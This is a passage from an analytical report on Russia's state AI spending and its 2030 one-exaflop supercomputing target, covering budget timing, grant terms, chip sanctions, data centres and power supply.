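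Without the current passport, outsiders can't tell how the 6.5 billion is divided between these lines. The missing breakdown matters most for the product grants. If they get 3 billion rubles a year, they could support hundreds of small firms or a handful of large systems, and a reader would judge those two uses quite differently.

### The December rush

Russian ministries spend much of their money at the very end of the year. The Digital Economy programme, which included the first AI project, had spent 64.3% of its 2024 budget by 1 December. By the end of the month it had spent 99.7%, or 145.7 billion rubles, according to KORUS Consulting's *"Цифровая экономика" в декабре 2024 г. добрала 35% недостающих расходов* (2025). It therefore spent roughly 52 billion rubles in December, about six times the monthly average for the rest of the year. Spending on national projects overall rose less sharply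 that month, from 83% to 99.6% of the budget.

Konstantin Smirnov, a commercial director at the IT consultancy KORUS, called this common practice. He attributed it more to the timing of contracts than to a rush to use up money, saying that both the state and private companies sign many contracts at the end of the year, for example to renew existing ones or to prepare for spending that starts in January.

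This is probably part of the explanation, but unused budget allocations in Russia also lapse on 31 December, so a ministry with money left has a strong reason to pay it out. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using the totals, because either would produce a jump in December.

The same pattern looks likely in 2026. National projects had spent 68% of their planned budget by 1 October, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Расходы бюджета РФ на нацпроекты на 1 октября составили 4,44 трлн рублей* (2026). By 1 November they had spent almost 75%, or 4.9 trillion rubles, according to PRIME's *Расходы бюджета на реализацию нацпроектов исполнены почти на 75%* (2026). That left about 1.6 trillion rubles for the last two months. Rossiyskaya Gazeta did not list the Data Economy among the fastest-spending projects in October. The slowest project it listed had spent 67.7% of its budget, so the Data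 Economy had probably spent a smaller share.

A low spending figure in autumn is therefore not evidence that the AI project is failing. A figure near 100% in January mostly shows that money has left the treasury, not that the project has succeeded. When the money goes through a grant fund, as it did for small firms under the first AI project, recipients may not start work until well into the next year.

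### Grants outside the project

Some of the largest state grants for AI come from outside the AI project. The government has a separate scheme for "particularly significant projects", in which companies introduce Russian-made IT systems in important industries. It has selected more than 200 projects since 2022, and 128 are finished.

In August 2026 Grigorenko approved 24 new projects worth 14.4 billion rubles, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. They cover transport, manufacturing, trade and agriculture. They average 600 million rubles each, considerably more than a research centre's yearly grant. Not all of them involve AI, so the full sum can't be counted as Russian AI spending.

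The state can currently pay up to half the cost of such a project. In August officials were working on raising this to 80% for projects that use AI. A company would then put in 20 million rubles to get 80 million from the state.

The argument for a larger grant is that AI projects are riskier than ordinary software projects. Companies also say cost is the main obstacle to adopting AI, and a larger grant directly reduces what they pay. But a company that pays a fifth of the cost instead of half has much less reason to think hard about whether a system is worth having. This is especially awkward because the government itself has complained that companies can't measure the benefits of AI.

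With a higher state share, the same budget also supports less AI work. One billion rubles in grants supports projects worth 2 billion at a 50% share but only 1.25 billion at 80%, so the scheme would fund over a third less work unless the government adds money.

The terms would also be oddly generous compared with those for research centres. A fundamental research centre's partners have to cover at least 23% of its costs, even on the most lenient reading of the 30% rule, while a company installing an AI system for its own use would pay 20%. Economists usually argue that fundamental research should get the larger share of public funding, because anyone can use published research, while a company keeps most of the benefit from its own system.

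## Computing power: the exaflop goal and the means of reaching it

Decree 124 set a target of at least 1 exaflop (10^18 arithmetic operations per second) for the combined power of Russian supercomputers in 2030, up from 0.073 exaflops in 2022. Capacity has to grow almost 14-fold in eight years, or about 39% a year. The Moscow Times (2024) listed a slightly smaller increase, "by an order of magnitude", among Putin's plans for AI. For comparison, El Capitan, a single US government machine, reached 1.7 exaflops in 2024.

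### Why precision matters

Simulations of weather or nuclear physics normally store each number in 64 bits. AI training mostly uses 16 or fewer, because neural networks tolerate rounding errors and the same chip works much faster at lower precision. The target doesn't appear to specify a precision, so the number of chips needed to meet it could vary by a factor of 15 or more.

The table shows how many Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would add up to one exaflop.

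| Precision | Speed of one H100, teraflops | H100s needed for 1 exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, rated | 1,979 | about 500 |
| 16-bit, rated | 989 | about 1,000 |
| 64-bit, rated | 67 | about 15,000 |
| 64-bit, measured | 39 | about 26,000 |

The first three rows use Nvidia's specifications. The last row is based on Eagle, a Microsoft machine with 14,400 H100s that scored 0.56 exaflops on Linpack, the 64-bit test used for the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. Real machines lose a good deal of their rated speed because the chips wait for data from one another.

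The 2022 baseline, the best evidence of what the decree counts, very probably uses measured 64-bit performance. The Linpack scores of the seven Russian machines in the November 2022 Top500 add up to 0.0737 exaflops, almost exactly the decree's figure.

A 16-bit target for 2030 would also have made little sense, because Yandex alone would have met it before Putin signed the decree. Its three supercomputers contain about 3,800 Nvidia A100s, an older chip rated at 312 teraflops at 16-bit precision, for a total of about 1.2 exaflops.

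Officials could still claim to have reached the goal by adding up figures at different precisions. Moscow State University rates its newest machine, MSU-270, at 400 petaflops (0.4 exaflops), more than five times the national total for 2022. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips could reach that rating at 8-bit precision under Nvidia's most generous assumptions. The same chips would reach about 4 petaflops on Linpack, so a progress report that included the 400-petaflop rating would be close to meaningless.

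Even if measured at 64-bit precision, the target is small next to the largest AI data centres. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with 100,000 H100s. That is roughly 100 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or about 4 on the Linpack measure. If Russia meets its target, all its supercomputers together will have about a quarter of the power that one American site had six years earlier, and companies have since built much larger sites.

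### The machines Russia has

| Machine | Owner | Linpack score in November 2022, petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 21.53 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 16.02 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 12.81 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 11.95 |
| Christofari | Sber | 6.67 |
| Lomonosov-2 | Moscow State University | 2.48 |
| GROM | MTS | 2.26 |
| Total | | 73.72 |

Yandex and Sber, the group around Sberbank, own 94% of this capacity. Yandex built its machines mainly to train models for its own products, such as search and translation. Sber uses its machines for its own models and also rents out time on them through a cloud service. MTS is a telecoms company. Lomonosov-2, with 3% of the total, is the only one of the seven machines that belongs to a university.

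Academic researchers therefore depend on a few smaller machines. A new AI faculty at Moscow State University, with a first class of 72 students, has access to the supercomputer the university unveiled in 2023, according to *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*. The Higher School of Economics (HSE University) has run the cHARISMa supercomputer since 2019 and upgraded it in December 2025. HSE plans to start a second one, mainly for AI, by the end of 2026, and says this will make it one of the few Russian universities with two.

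In November 2023, Putin asked the government, an alliance of AI companies and the Academy of Sciences to create a way for scientists to use the country's supercomputers, Interfax reported. The request is sensible but hard to carry out, because companies own nearly all the capacity and have their own models to train.

The Top500 also leaves out a lot, because owners submit their results voluntarily and military and nuclear-weapons laboratories generally have no reason to publish theirs. The 0.073 figure is best read as the power of Russia's publicly known large machines.

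### Chips

All the large AI machines in the table run on Nvidia chips, which Russia can no longer buy openly. The United States tightened its export controls after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped sales to Russia the following month. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) lists equipment, investment and staff as three shortages that could stop the AI strategy.

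Sberbank is more optimistic in public. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, praised the resilience of Russian developers under sanctions meant to limit their computing resources and stressed the value of experimentation, according to Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030*. A team with few chips can indeed do useful work on smaller or more efficient models, but the exaflop target measures hardware, so better algorithms don't count toward it.

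Chips still reach Russia through third countries. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight H100 chips. If all the servers were full, the shipments would contain about 8,900 chips, or 0.35 exaflops on the Linpack measure, nearly five times the 2022 baseline.

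This is an upper estimate, because some of the servers may have had weaker chips, and buyers may have split them among many systems too small to count as supercomputers. Still, it suggests that sanctions have not made the target unattainable. They make chips more expensive and supplies less reliable, and they leave buyers without the manufacturer's support.

Putin has told the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI research and development, Verdict reported, citing Reuters. China makes its own AI chips, most notably Huawei's Ascend series, but Chinese companies want them too. Huawei also designed the chips for low-precision AI work, so a Russian company could use them to build a very useful AI cluster that would add almost nothing to a computing total measured in 64-bit operations.

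The same is increasingly true of American chips. Nvidia rates its B300, a newer and much faster AI chip than the H100, at only about 1.25 teraflops at 64-bit precision, so reaching one exaflop would take some 800,000 of them. A 64-bit target therefore favors older chips, or chips designed for scientific computing, over the best chips for AI, which is a serious flaw in an AI strategy. A better indicator would measure 16-bit performance separately, with a new baseline and a much higher target.

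Putin includes electronic components in the infrastructure that Russia needs for its own AI, according to NEI Magazine. Russian companies have designed processors, but before 2022 they relied on Taiwan's TSMC to manufacture the advanced ones. Russia's own factories make chips using processes of around 90 nanometres or older, several generations behind the 5-nanometre-class process used for the H100. They are very unlikely to supply a competitive AI chip by 2030.

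### Who pays

At the price in the Indian shipments, about $270,000 per server, the 26,000 H100s needed for a measured exaflop would cost roughly $870 million, or 73 billion rubles, excluding buildings and power. That is more than the roughly 52 billion rubles the AI project is due to get in 2025–2029.

The project plans to subsidise computing capacity. After the research-centre grants, it has 6.5 billion rubles left for 2026. Spending all of that on servers at the same price would add only about 0.09 exaflops and leave nothing for start-ups or degree programmes.

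A subsidy may not add any computing capacity. If a research group uses one to rent time on Sber's machines, the group benefits, but national capacity stays the same unless the extra demand leads Sber to buy more chips. Renting is probably still the better use of a small grant programme's money, because a university that buys its own cluster also has to run and replace it.

Most of the cost of the exaflop will therefore fall on companies, and on state bodies outside the AI project. No indicator seems to require any of them to pay it. The Unified Plan has very specific digital indicators, such as fast internet access for 97% of households by 2030 and a shared staffing platform for 60% of government bodies, but none of the indicators for its first ten digital targets measures computing power.

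### The supercomputer roadmap

The government's main document on supercomputers is a roadmap that it published on 16 March 2026. The science ministry coordinates it. The other participants, according to www1.ru's *Mishustin approved a roadmap for supercomputers*, are:

- the ministries of digital development, labour, health, transport, and industry and trade
- the state corporations Rosatom (nuclear power), Rostec (arms and technology) and Roscosmos (space)
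- the Kurchatov Institute, Moscow State University and the Academy of Sciences

This list does not include Yandex and Sber, although they own nearly all of Russia's capacity in the Top500. It also leaves out the Ministry of Economic Development, despite its role in the AI project.

The roadmap starts with common requirements for shared supercomputer centres and rules for giving scientists and important industrial companies access to them. Until now each organisation has built its own system to its own standards. The government also wants a strategy for the next version of the research network that links hundreds of universities and institutes, and a concept for a federal programme on Russian supercomputer software and algorithms. Interfax's *Russian govt approves roadmap for developing supercomputer infrastructure* (2026) adds that universities will change their courses to train more engineers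 and programmers.

Almost all of these measures produce documents. Neither account of the roadmap mentions a budget, a deadline or an amount of computing power. Even if the government carried out the whole roadmap, Russia might be no closer to one exaflop. Common access rules could still help scientists considerably, and they are cheap compared with new machines.

www1.ru is more positive. It calls the roadmap the first systematic attempt to coordinate Russian supercomputing, and expects the state to connect existing centres instead of building from scratch. Connecting centres does help when one has idle machines and another has a queue. It is much less useful for training a large AI model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and slow links between cities would leave them waiting.

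### The proposed national centre

In April 2025 Putin told the government to consider creating a national supercomputer centre and to report by 15 July, according to www1.ru's *National Supercomputer Center May Appear in Russia* (2025). The centre would be open to researchers across the country. Mishustin was responsible for carrying out the instruction, which also stressed training staff to run the machine, according to News On AIR's *Russian President Putin Orders Study on National Supercomputer Centre* (2025).

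Putin's instructions, summarised in AK&M's *Vladimir Putin instructed the Cabinet of Ministers* (2025), also cover 3D printing, robotic laboratories and the use of AI and computer modelling to develop new materials faster. This suggests that the centre is meant more for science and engineering, where 64-bit precision is useful, than for training chatbots.

The government doesn't seem to have announced a site, a budget or an opening date since then. The instruction to "consider" a large new centre didn't commit anyone to building it. The roadmap came eight months after the reporting deadline and deals mostly with existing centres, so the government may have decided against a new one or may not have found the money.

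### Data centres

The government has been more active on data centres, which house servers of all kinds. In September 2025 Mishustin announced eight new ones with room for more than 10,000 server racks, as part of an infrastructure plan that runs to 2036, according to Xinhua's *Russia plans to build eight new data centers by 2036* (2025).

Converting racks into exaflops is hard because the result depends on which servers the racks hold. If each of the 10,000 racks held one server with eight H100s, together they would provide about 3 exaflops on the Linpack benchmark, whereas ordinary servers for websites and government databases would add almost nothing. The plan also ends six years after the deadline for the exaflop target.

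By October 2026 the list of planned projects had grown to 42 data centres, digital minister Maksut Shadaev told a parliamentary committee, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. They ranged from projects still seeking funding to those finishing construction, so some may never open. About three quarters of existing data centres are in the Moscow region, and Shadaev wants more in the Urals and Eastern Siberia, where there is spare electricity.

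Siberia should suit AI training fairly well. A training run can last for weeks, and its result is the same even if the nearest user is 4,000 kilometres away. Services that need very fast replies are a better fit for Moscow.

The government's AI subcommittee has drafted criteria for which buildings count as AI data centres and could get special support. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing the business news outlet RBC, lists several:

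- AI equipment makes up at least 30% of the total
- nobody mines cryptocurrency on the site
- the building is in Russia, and the operator owns it or has a long lease
- the applicant is a public body or an organisation under Russian control

Earlier proposals for support included free connection to the power grid, priority in the connection queue, tax and rent relief, and cheaper electricity. As of October, the government had not approved any of them.

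The 30% threshold is low enough that an operator could fill most of a building with ordinary servers and still qualify for discounted power meant for AI. A threshold may be necessary, since few Russian data centres do only AI, but it would be simple to limit the discount to the electricity that the AI equipment uses. The ownership rule also seems to exclude Chinese-controlled data centres, which could have brought in both money and chips.

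In late November, Putin also asked the presidential AI commission to work out a system of public-private partnerships to build data centres faster, CNews reported. In such partnerships, the state usually shares the cost or guarantees some of the income, while a company builds and runs the site. The request fits the budget figures, because the state has not set aside nearly enough to build the centres alone. But it also means that officials are still deciding how to finance them four years before the deadline.

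### Electricity

Russia's usual selling points for data centres are cheap power and a cold climate that cuts cooling costs. *Центрам обработки данных в России пока не развернуться в полную силу* (Nezavisimaya Gazeta, 2026) argues that these advantages are not enough for AI.

Putin said in November 2025 that data centres' power consumption would more than triple this decade, according to Lokmat Times. He wants to coordinate the centres' locations with the national energy system, continue building them next to nuclear plants, and construct 38 new reactors in less than two decades. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin* reported that he also announced a move to serial production of small nuclear stations, both floating and on land. The AI task force he proposed was to prioritise data centres and their energy supply, according to Digital Watch's *Kremlin launches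 new push for domestic AI development*.

Small reactors will probably come too late for the 2030 target. The Unified Plan mentions pilot plants, and its indicator for key small-reactor technologies is 1 in both 2026 and 2030. Gas is faster in principle, but Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, said in November 2026, speaking about data centres worldwide, that the wait for gas turbines had reached four to five years (RBC, 2026, *Дмитриев назвал ограничения для роста числа ЦОДов в мире*). A turbine ordered now might arrive in 2031. The Unified Plan includes Russian-made gas turbines of all sizes, which would shorten the wait if factories can deliver them.

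Electricity is a minor problem for the exaflop target. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 26,000 chips would need around 33 megawatts, or perhaps 40 with cooling. That is about 4% of the output of one large nuclear reactor. Power would become a limit only if Russia tried to build on the scale of the biggest American sites.

### Progress so far

Russia's total computing power on the Top500 list fell slightly between 2022 and November 2024, to 0.071 exaflops. Six of the seven Russian machines listed in 2022 were still there, but GROM had dropped off as the entry threshold rose, and no new Russian machines had joined. With steady growth of 39% a year, Russia would have had about 0.14 exaflops at the end of 2024 and would reach 0.27 by the end of 2026.

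The true total is almost certainly higher, because companies that bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries have a strong reason to keep their machines out of international rankings, where American officials could see them. If most of the servers that Bloomberg traced are running in large clusters, Russia may even be ahead of schedule.

Officials have given Russia's rank in computing power instead of a total. Chernyshenko told participants in a Eurasian IT forum that Russia was among the top ten countries for total supercomputer power, according to www1.ru's *Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko*. A rank depends on what other countries build and doesn't show how far Russia is from one exaflop. The government could publish a yearly total, along with the numerical precision and method used to measure it, without naming the computers' owners or their suppliers.
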